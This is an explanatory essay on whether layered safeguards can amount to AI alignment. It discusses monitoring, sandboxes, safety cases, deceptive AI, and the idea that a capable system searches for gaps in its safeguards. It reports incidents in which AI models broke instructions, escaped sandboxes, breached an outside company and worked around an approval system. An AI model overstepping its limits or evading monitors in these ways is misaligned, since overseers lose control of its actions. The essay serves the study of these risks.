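# Risk mitigation and structural guarantees in AI alignment: can redundancy amount to alignment?

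## What it means to reduce risk and what it means to guarantee safety

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. Nobody has a method that does this reliably for the most capable systems, so most developers use several protections, each of which may fail, and rely on them not all failing at once.

Researchers disagree about whether redundancy can ever amount to alignment. Some think that enough well-chosen protections, even imperfect ones, can make a system as safe as anyone could ask. Others reply that protections only lower the chance of harm and don't change the system itself. In their view, a system is aligned only if some property of its design keeps it aligned and its makers can show that the property holds.

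The difference between reducing risk and guaranteeing safety matters most for systems that act on their own. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still decides whether to use it. An agent reads its surroundings, makes a plan and carries it out by running code or sending messages, so it may do damage before anyone looks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of protections for agents, treats an agent as a pipeline in which a failure at any stage can cascade through the later ones. It concludes that developers need protections at most or all stages at once.

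### Alignment methods and barriers

A safeguard is any measure used to prevent harm from an AI system. Some safeguards are alignment methods, which developers use in training or design to try to shape what the system tries to do. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate highly. Other safeguards are barriers, which stop or limit harm whatever the system is trying to do. Examples include a filter on dangerous output, a monitor that halts suspicious actions, and a computer isolated from the internet.

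Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make nearly the same distinction. They use "forward alignment" for training and design interventions, and "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which reduce harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) compares alignment to education, which can lower the crime rate but cannot abolish crime. It contrasts this with permission controls, which restrict what a system can do regardless of its internal state.

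That last claim is right about how a permission control works, since a locked folder blocks a well-meaning agent and a hostile one alike. But the hostile agent will put effort into finding a way around the lock, so the chance that the barrier fails still depends on what the system is trying to do.

Every safeguard has failure modes, which Dung and Mai define as conditions in which the safeguard has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Training on human ratings, for instance, assumes that the raters can recognise good work, so a task too hard for them to judge is a failure mode of that method. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means using several safeguards, any one of which should be enough alone, so that harm requires all of them to fail. This layered approach is called defence in depth.

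### Swiss cheese and its arithmetic

The standard picture of defence in depth comes from the study of accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The layers may be machines (alarms, automatic shutdowns), people (surgeons, pilots, control room operators) or procedures. All of them have holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard through.

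Reason traced the holes to two sources. "Active failures" are slips and violations by people working directly with the system. "Latent conditions" are weaknesses that designers and managers build in, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and may lie dormant for years. His example of an active failure is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off successive safety systems before the explosion. This case is awkward for the Swiss cheese model because one group removed several layers of defence in a row. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health workers understand the metaphor, notes that it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That emphasis suits hospital mishaps better than it suits an attacker or AI system that searches for holes.

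The appeal of the strategy is easiest to see in numbers. If *n* safeguards each fail with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, then the probability that all of them fail is

*pⁿ*.

Dung and Mai compare a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten much worse ones that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the chance of harm is 0.1, the same as with only one of them, and the developer would do better with the safeguard that fails one time in a hundred.

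The chance that two safeguards both fail equals the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first already has*. If each fails with probability *p*, the second factor is *p* when the failures are independent and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Even a rare shared cause can invalidate a calculation that assumes independence. Suppose that one event, with a probability of one in a thousand, would disable all ten safeguards at once. The chance of harm is then at least one in a thousand, and adding safeguards that the same event would disable cannot bring it lower. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, reports that safeguards in hospitals fail together more often than independence would predict. Dung and Mai tentatively expect AI alignment methods to share many failure modes too.

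In the formula, *n* counts only safeguards that could each stop the same hazard, and many layered defences are not built that way. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* presents its layers as complements, each aimed at a different failure mode and giving only residual cover for gaps elsewhere. If an attacker plants false data in what an agent reads, guardrails on the agent's actions cannot fully undo the damage. A developer may therefore list ten layers when *n* for a given attack is only one or two.

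### What a guarantee consists of

A structural guarantee is a claim that a system keeps to some property as long as certain assumptions hold, supported by a derivation of the property from those assumptions and the way the system is built. For example, a program might be guaranteed never to write to files outside its own folder, provided that the operating system enforces permissions as its manual describes. Without that assumption, the claim is probably false. The guarantee also needs a derivation, in this case an argument that covers everything the program could do, because otherwise we could only hope that the claim is true.

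Such a guarantee can be probabilistic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for building AI systems with such guarantees, which hold relative to a mathematical model of the world. The strongest kind it describes is a formal proof that a system will meet its safety specification for all inputs. Weaker kinds include a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. A guarantee is structural when it comes from an argument about the system's design. A design argument showing that a system will break a rule at most once in a million uses is therefore a structural guarantee, even though it allows for failure.

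Conversely, a very low failure rate is not by itself a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. Such a car probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as driving conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to these cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold, and the test record would not show it. Testers can also miss problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

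Theory is useful because it supports conclusions about cases that nobody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues give bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The example only partly supports their argument, since 0.4% is not zero and engineers learned a good deal from the collapses.

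Redundancy can also support a guarantee. The formula *pⁿ* follows from assumptions about the value of *p* and the independence of the failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if engineers can show that two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n* (where *n* is a large number, not the number of components), and that the failures are independent, the combined rate is at most 1/*n*². Their examples are a car that detects objects with separate kinds of sensor and a set of different models that screen for malicious inputs. Independence is hard to show, but the calculation gives a structural guarantee about the stack only if the developer has established independence from evidence about how the parts work, rather than assumed it.

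Even a sound guarantee does not remove every failure mode. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that guarantees of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose depend on the chosen specification and world model. Dung and Mai add that the formal definition of safety may be too narrow to rule out some catastrophes, or that the provably safe system may perform so poorly that nobody uses it.

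### A reactor that damps itself

Nuclear engineering illustrates the difference. A power reactor needs cooling even after the chain reaction stops, because the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. Suppose a pump pushes cooling water through the core, with two spare pumps behind it. Each pump needs power, a signal to start and intact pipes. Engineers can make the set very reliable by adding pumps and separating their power supplies, but the arithmetic above still applies, including the effect of shared causes of failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) classes equipment like this as engineered safety. Such equipment remains "in principle subject to failure", however low the probability.

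In the summer of 1956 the physicist Edward Teller led a group at General Atomic, a new company in San Diego, that set out to design a safe reactor. Freeman Dyson, a member of the group, recalled in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics*, that Teller wanted a reactor so safe that you could let a crowd of school children into the control room and "no matter what sort of nonsense they did, the thing couldn't blow up." According to the IAEA's *History, Development and Future of TRIGA Research Reactors* (2016), which draws on Dyson's book, Teller held that "engineered safety was not good enough". The fuel itself had to keep the reactor safe, even if someone simultaneously pulled out all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so limit the reaction.

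Dyson's solution was the warm neutron principle, which he explains in Web of Stories' *How the warm neutron principle works*. Slow, "cold" neutrons split uranium more readily than warm ones, so a reactor contains a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, Dyson says, a runaway reaction heats the fuel in a fraction of a second while the water is still cold. The neutrons coming out of the water are therefore also cold and keep splitting uranium as readily as before, so the reactor can blow up.

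The group mixed a moderator, zirconium hydride, into the uranium fuel. When this fuel heats up, the hydrogen inside it does too, within a microsecond. Neutrons that pass through the hot hydride gain energy, and the warmer neutrons split fewer uranium nuclei. More of them escape into the surrounding water, which is still cold and absorbs them. The reaction dies down without any moving parts or action by an operator.

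The designers could calculate the effect before they built the reactor. They predicted that at room temperature each degree of heating would cut the multiplication factor (the average number of new fissions that each fission leads to) by about 3 parts in 100,000. Tests on a trial core with electric heaters gave 3 to 6 parts in 100,000 between 20 and 120 °C. A simple approximation, the Nordheim–Fuchs model, then gives the average rise in fuel temperature after a sudden jump in the reaction:

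Δ*T* = 2Δ*k* / *α*

Here *α* is the size of the cut per degree, and Δ*k* is how far the jump takes the reactor past the point where the neutrons released at the instant of fission can sustain the reaction alone. With *α* at 10⁻⁴, the IAEA history's general figure for these reactors, and Δ*k* at 0.01, the fuel warms by 200 °C on average. The model assumes no heat leaves the fuel during the pulse and omits the neutrons that fission products release a little later.

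The reactor, named TRIGA, first ran in 1958. At a ceremony in June 1959, the physicist Niels Bohr pulled a switch that sent its power to about 1,500 megawatts, and the power then fell to half a megawatt without human intervention. (Dyson, speaking from memory, put the peak at 1,000.) The guaranteed property is that the reactor returns to a stable state with undamaged fuel after the control rods are suddenly withdrawn. The guarantee assumes fuel of the specified composition and a jump of limited size. The designers derived the property from neutron physics they had checked by measurement.

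The guarantee is also narrow. The IAEA history repeatedly limits its claim that TRIGA reactors are inherently safe to "reactivity insertion events", meaning sudden changes that speed up the reaction. The fuel has a temperature limit of about 1,150 °C, or about 950 °C if its metal cladding gets equally hot, because hydrogen escaping from the hydride puts the cladding under stress. Someone still has to supervise fuel handling. The warm neutrons stop a runaway reaction, but they don't cool the fuel. Small TRIGAs can survive the loss of their cooling water, but higher-power ones have an emergency cooling system, which is an engineered safeguard.

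The 1991 IAEA guide builds this restriction into its terms. It calls a design that eliminates one hazard inherently safe "with respect to the eliminated hazard", and advises against calling a whole plant inherently safe, since eliminating every hazard appears impossible at practical power-station sizes. It reserves "inherent" for safety that cannot fail at all, a stricter standard than a structural guarantee has to meet. Its definitions also had to pass a "sanity test", which ruled out any definition that would have let someone describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe based on what people knew before the accidents.

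Teller's group could derive the behaviour of TRIGA fuel from known physics, but an AI developer who wants an equivalent cannot easily do the same for a neural network. Dung and Mai observe that neural networks are hard to prove safe mathematically because they are highly non-linear statistical models of often chaotic processes, such as human behaviour.

### What "aligned" describes

Much of the dispute over redundancy depends on an ambiguity in the word "aligned". It can describe a system's aims, meaning that the system is trying to do what its designers or users intend, or it can describe results, meaning that the system does no harm. Dung and Mai use the second meaning when they say that alignment research develops techniques to ensure that AI systems "do not cause harm".

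Either can occur without the other. An agent with hostile aims may harm nobody for years if it runs on a sealed computer, but it would be aligned only in the sense of results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives a hypothetical example of the reverse, in which a model has to build a secure chat application without attacking any software. The model finds a vulnerability and follows its instructions by never exploiting it, but the workaround it writes may show other people where the flaw is, which could lead to harm.

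If "aligned" describes a system's results, redundancy can amount to alignment, provided there are enough good barriers to make failures sufficiently rare. If it describes the system's aims, barriers cannot amount to alignment however rare failures become, because they do not change what the system is trying to do. Alignment methods do act on aims, but it is less clear that combining them provides redundancy. Barriers can be arranged in sequence so that only one has to work, whereas training methods applied to one model all alter the same network, and a later one may undo what an earlier one achieved.

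Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to ask about a system's aims. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* argues that a sufficiently intelligent system can learn to appear aligned, and that observers cannot tell whether it really is, because they cannot see what the valuable part of the system is doing inside. If this is right, a system with the wrong aims and one with the right aims could have identical records while the barriers worked, and the difference would show only once the barriers failed.

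## The case that layers of protection are enough

Supporters of layered protection generally accept that a system's good record may not reveal its aims, and conclude that developers should plan for being wrong about any one safeguard. The AI researcher Beren Millidge took this position in 2023. He expects success to come from many imperfect methods used at the same time, and he argued against the assumption that alignment has exactly one solution, with humanity doomed until somebody finds it and safe afterward.

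Millidge sorts these methods into three groups. "Alignment" covers attempts to keep a system from wanting to hurt people in the first place, for example through better training signals. "Constraint" means limiting what the system can do, such as by restricting its memory and computing power or making it plan only a short way ahead. "Containment" covers isolated environments, tripwires, automatic shutdowns and continual monitoring. If a developer uses *N* techniques that fail independently, the chance that a hostile system defeats them all is

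*p*(failure)ᴺ,

the same calculation as *pⁿ* above. (Millidge's post has 1 − *p*(failure) as the base, evidently a slip, since the stack would then get more dangerous as its parts improved.)

Constraints can also lower the failure rates of the other two groups of layers, because a system with less computing power is less able to search for holes in them. In that case, multiplying together failure rates that developers measured without the constraint would overstate the danger.

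### No single method is reliable enough

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Some researchers hoped it could provide most of what is needed to make AI safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for it in his essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". Developers can filter a model's outputs, but there are a huge number of ways to trick the model, and they discover each one only in practice. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically. Interpretability might also expose a deceptive system, since internal activity seems harder to fake than answers.

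Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he argues against relying on it. He now expects neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to provide such safeguards without a breakthrough. The best tools have built-in errors, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, because a search may have missed it.

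In the comments under Nanda's post, one reader suggested that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could then run only the part they understood. Another replied that, to their knowledge, no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covered.

Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks this is probably unachievable, so he recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences, including interpretability, which he describes in his summary as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". The aim is to improve the odds of catching a misaligned system and to make deception riskier for it.

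Nanda does not think layers will be enough for every system. He is pessimistic about any safeguard against a superintelligence, a system far smarter than people. He sees three options: not building one, relying on automated researchers to find better methods first, or deploying it without reliable safeguards. His case for layering is much stronger for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, which people may still be able to evaluate and control.

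Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, just as none has made computers secure. He suspects the algorithms inside AI systems are messy, so a description simple enough for people to follow would be wrong too often to rely on. But he thinks developers should be able to get AI systems to follow detailed written rules as reliably as the stakes demand, perhaps by spending more on safety where the stakes are higher. He says nobody knows how to do this yet.

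### Precedents in other industries

Other industries have become very safe without a perfect safeguard. Barak cites commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Millidge cites bridges, which engineers build with wide safety margins and extra supports so that they stand even if some parts fail, rather than trying to make them indestructible.

Millidge thinks computer security is a closer match, because its defenders face intelligent opponents. They mostly rely on safety margins, overlapping protections and people they pay to attack the system. He considers proofs of security extremely expensive at best, and a proof about a program's code cannot stop an attacker who breaks into the building or deceives an employee.

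Dalrymple and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from bridges, crediting better theory for their safety. Both accounts are partly right. To make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, an engineer must first know the load, and that takes theory. AI developers have no comparable figure for how hard a capable system might push against its safeguards, so they cannot easily say how much margin is enough.

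Barak also notes two limits to the comparison with aviation. Airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100, or roughly 9% a year. He expects AI to develop much faster, as if transport had gone from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Airlines can also track one simple outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Aviation therefore supports the claim that layering can eventually make a dangerous technology very safe, but it gives little reason to expect this within a few years.

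### What a system does not know about its safeguards

Unlike a plane, a misaligned AI system might look for ways around its safeguards and defeat them all at once. Millidge replies that the system lacks exact information about which safeguards are in place and, if developers are careful, cannot get it without setting off an alarm.

Barak makes a related argument that monitoring can deter people from misusing AI. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that burglars stay away because of your alarm, not your lock. If a model's only protection is refusing harmful requests, an attacker can keep asking until one attempt succeeds. If the developer also monitors requests, any of those attempts could expose the attacker.

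Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful request has a 1% chance of getting past the model's refusals. An attacker who makes 100 attempts then has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the attacker instead needs 100 requests to finish a project, a weak monitor that misses each one 95% of the time has only about a 0.6% chance of missing them all. Both results assume that the requests succeed or fail independently, but an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor never notices can reuse it.

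Nanda suggests several tests that exploit what a model does not know. Developers can question many copies of the model that cannot coordinate, and look for inconsistent answers. They can give it a fake opportunity to misbehave. They can also edit its written reasoning so that the model seems to have already concluded it is not being tested.

These methods become weaker as models learn more about their situation. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models know, for example, that "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Developers also publish accounts of their safeguards, which may well end up in later models' training data. Models can also learn from repeated attempts. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its models could find and work around an approval system's blind spots. Millidge's argument is therefore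 strongest for safeguards that are new, secret or unpredictable, and weaker for those a system has met many times.

### Learning from failures

Developers can also find gaps in a system's protections by using it, and then fix them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. The company had given staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, but this one often kept trying. In one case it posted results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

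OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and it added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

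This is modest evidence. A few weeks is a short time, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those same failures in mind.

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI expanded its monitoring again and tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

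In September a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had not built the monitor around that incident. Isolation had failed, as it had with the long-running model and in the Hugging Face incident, but another layer detected the failure quickly, as supporters of layering would hope.

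### How OpenAI combines its safeguards

In November 2026, OpenAI set out its strategy in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It calls the strategy defence in depth and changes the balance between layers as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring and keeps the training systems off the live internet. Once staff and then customers use the model, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

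OpenAI does not claim that any single layer is sufficient. It says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Still, OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model gains access to the outside world, which is uncomfortable because a mistake could then affect more people.

Developers increasingly argue for their safeguards in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the idea to training by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any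 frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from scores on its work.

The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard:

- **Alignment training.** Developers repair faulty training tasks so that the model does not earn high scores by cheating. They also track whether it recognises when it is in a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.
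- **Containment.** Developers strengthen the sandbox and the computers that host it, then use versions of the model from partway through training to look for gaps. They store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

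The rule about graders helps keep two layers separate. If graders scored the chain of thought, training could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. An alignment method would then have damaged a barrier by making monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

OpenAI also wants people to check the argument. According to a Chinese news report (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*), someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run, which is a form of redundancy. But the reviewers may all rely on the same documents, so an error that the dissenting report misses could mislead them all.

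OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also leave out deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the release of its more dangerous models only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" their risks, which means some risk can remain.

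Researchers at Anthropic took a similar position in 2024, when they sketched possible safety cases for AI. They thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but they still wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on an alert. OpenAI built a central stop system for its research computers, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and is meant to stop the output if Control Room itself breaks down. Each job needs permission from the central system to keep using a model, so OpenAI does not have to trust the job to shut itself down, as CIOL notes. OpenAI has not published independent tests of how well this works. A monitor and a stop switch also count as only one safeguard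 in the formula, since harm can get through if either fails.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its alignment work and safeguards, to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

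### Why a demand for guarantees could do harm

Millidge argues against rejecting a safeguard merely because it could fail in theory, since every safeguard in use could. He would rather ask whether it reduces the danger enough to justify its cost, how closely its failures correlate with those of other safeguards, and whether it covers their weaknesses.

Waiting for a guarantee could also leave developers too little time to build other protections. Barak says they have to build some of these well before they need them. Software companies, for example, can fix a newly discovered flaw quickly only if they already have a secure way to send out updates. Even known problems can take years to fix. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a function for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, but many systems were still using MD5 in 2020. Nanda argues that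 a method can be worth having even if it would not work on a superintelligence, because earlier systems may be dangerous too.

Cost is another worry, since even ordinary safeguards are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and that tighter security significantly delayed research. OpenAI also said that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. If developers had to prove their systems safe at far greater cost, some might give up and skip the cheaper measures as well.

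That last step is a guess about how companies would behave. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 does not confirm it, since the company accepted the costs and delays. The objection is also strongest against a demand for one guarantee that covers everything. TRIGA's designers guaranteed a single property of their reactor and still used ordinary safeguards against other hazards, so asking for a narrow guarantee need not delay other safeguards.

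### The need for independence

Millidge concedes that his weakest assumption is probably that safeguards fail independently. A powerful enough misaligned system might break them all at once, in which case the correlation between their failures would approach 1. His main reply is that the system does not know which safeguards it faces, but this becomes less reassuring as models learn more about how developers test and monitor them.

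Nanda values interpretability partly because it may fail in different ways from behavioural tests. But one reader who works on controlling untrusted AI thought Nanda relied too much on reading a model's chain of thought, because future systems may reason in a form that people cannot follow. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Greater capability could therefore weaken several layers at once, which fits Dung and Mai's expectation that many alignment methods share failure modes.

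Barak also thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence if aligned ones had more resources and used them to defend people. The harm a hostile system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. But this defence, too, requires the systems to fail independently. If developers train the defending systems with the same methods as the hostile one, they may all share the flaw that made it hostile.

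## The case that no number of layers makes a system aligned

More varied layers might avoid the shared flaw that would defeat Barak's defence. Some critics think variety would still not be enough, for four separate reasons: layers don't change a system's aims; a system that searches for gaps in its layers will find them; layers that are themselves AI systems also need to be aligned; and a layer that works against today's systems may fail against stronger ones.

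### Barriers leave aims alone

The first argument follows from defining alignment by a system's aims. A barrier changes only what a system can do, so no number of barriers can make a misaligned system aligned. The only possible dispute is whether barriers leave aims unchanged, and they can affect aims indirectly. When OpenAI's long-running model broke its instructions, the company used what it learned to train the model further. But any change in the model's aims came from the training, and pausing its access alone would not have changed them.

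Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, turns this point into a design rule in *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. The rule is that the people running a highly capable AI and the AI itself "should never come into conflict". If the system has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make it want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. A related test is to imagine that the system suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing. If that would be a disaster, only the system's lack of power is preventing one now.

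Yudkowsky would still keep an AI under development off the internet, but only as a fallback. He points out that nuclear plants have a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but nobody plans to let the core melt down just because the shell is there. Teller's group used similar reasoning when it relied on the fuel itself to keep its reactor safe.

Someone who cares only about harm may not mind if a system has bad aims, as long as it never gets to act on them. Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building advanced AI out of many limited systems, goes further. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he writes that aligning a superintelligent entity is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety. It isn't sufficient because the people who deploy an obedient system may be careless or malicious, and it isn't necessary because nobody has to package great intelligence as one entity. The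 work could instead be divided roughly as it already is in large organisations. Some models could compete to propose plans, and people could choose among the plans with advice from other models. Specialised agents would then carry out the steps while further systems checked budgets and milestones.

Yudkowsky also judges success by results. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes in *AGI Ruin*. So even by his standard, the argument about aims cannot show that layering is dangerous. The argument still matters in one practical way, because developers want to use what a contained system produces, and keeping the system off the internet does not make its advice honest.

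The argument also does not apply to redundancy among alignment methods, since those do act on aims. Suppose a developer has five methods, each with an even chance of giving a system the right aims, and any one of them would be enough. If they succeed or fail independently, the system has about a 97% chance of being aligned. The system still either has the right aims or doesn't, and the 97% describes how confident the developer can be that it does.

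A barrier that fails 3% of the time lets through about three attempts in a hundred, but if a model has a 3% chance of having the wrong aims, a developer who runs a thousand identical copies will probably have either no misaligned systems or a thousand. A 97% chance of the right aims is also optimistic, because training methods applied to one network can undo each other's effects.

### Gaps that a search can find

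In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in the layers line up briefly and mostly by chance. Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* that a capable system would look for a way through.

His argument starts with a system that searches for whichever option scores highest on some criterion. Its developers dislike the option it finds, so they forbid it but leave the criterion unchanged. The system then moves to the best option still allowed, which will often be very similar. If there are too many similar options for anyone to list, the problem will keep coming back.

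Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it gets smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, so they penalise every known drug, and it starts to research a new one. They forbid it to drug anyone by force, and it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After another penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well until it thinks of altering people's brains directly, by which time the programmers can no longer edit it against its will.

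In symbols, the system's preferences at round *i* are a utility function *U*ᵢ, which gives each outcome a score, and its best available option is *X*ᵢ. The programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ that covers *X*ᵢ:

*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ

For a while, the new best option looks fine. Once the system can consider more options, the best one under *U*ᵢ₊₁ is a close variant of *X*ᵢ that narrowly avoids the penalty.

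Yudkowsky's argument applies only when the setting is too complicated to check exhaustively and nobody can write down the goal exactly, which is true of most of what people want from AI. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to it. Chess is too large to check this way, but the programmer can define checkmate exactly and so does not need to patch the goal.

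A commenter named Paul agreed that a system built this way would be hopeless, so he doubted that sensible people would build one. He argued that if nobody can define what they want, they should not build a machine that maximises an explicit definition of it. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also end up maximising something over a large range of options. Today's language models do not have a utility function that programmers edit line by line, which supports Paul's view. But reinforcement learning does search for behaviour that earns high scores, and as stated on Arbital, the argument applies to any search that can find a similar option when the first is blocked.

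The penalties in this story are meant to change the system's goal, so strictly speaking they are alignment methods. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to barriers in his entry on the non-adversarial principle. A developer who relies on a barrier to keep an AI offline is hoping that the AI's search for ways to get online will fail, even though it may cover options the developer never imagined.

How much does searching help? Suppose *n* layers each let a given attempt through with probability *p*, independently, and the system can try *N* different attempts. The chance that at least one gets through every layer is

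1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ.

If three layers each miss one attempt in ten, a single attempt gets past all three one time in a thousand, but 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A fourth layer lowers that chance to about 26%. Layers are therefore worth having against a blind search, since each new one makes the system search ten times as long. To show that layers are nearly useless, the critics need the stronger premise that a capable system can get past an extra layer with little extra effort.

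Oscar Delaney accepts something like this for very capable attackers. Delaney (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that no quantity of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus software will stop a state that can exploit flaws nobody else knows about, and that one highly secure layer is better against such an attacker.

In a simple model, each layer has a strength, and it stops every attacker below that strength and none above it. Ten layers of strength 3 then stop the same attackers as one, while a single layer of strength 8 stops many more. Real layers fall somewhere between this model and one in which every attacker needs luck to get past each layer.

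Delaney adds that extra layers interact, which makes the whole defence harder to analyse and gives an attacker more to exploit. A small team may also get further by concentrating on one layer. He worries that researchers who find alignment daunting will build many less important defences instead of attempting it.

He does not think defence in depth is generally a mistake. Money spent on one layer eventually brings smaller returns, different threats need different defences, and even a weak layer may delay an attacker or raise an alarm. But he would much prefer to base the claim that a superintelligence is aligned on one strong argument with easily checked steps than on many fuzzy ones. He concedes that such arguments are hard to find, and that an argument that the risk is tiny may contain an unnoticed mistake.

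One reader objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one can fail, and do not treat defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. Delaney replied that limited resources force that choice. Both are right, but about different decisions. A developer with a strong layer should usually add another, while one with only weak layers may do better to strengthen one of them.

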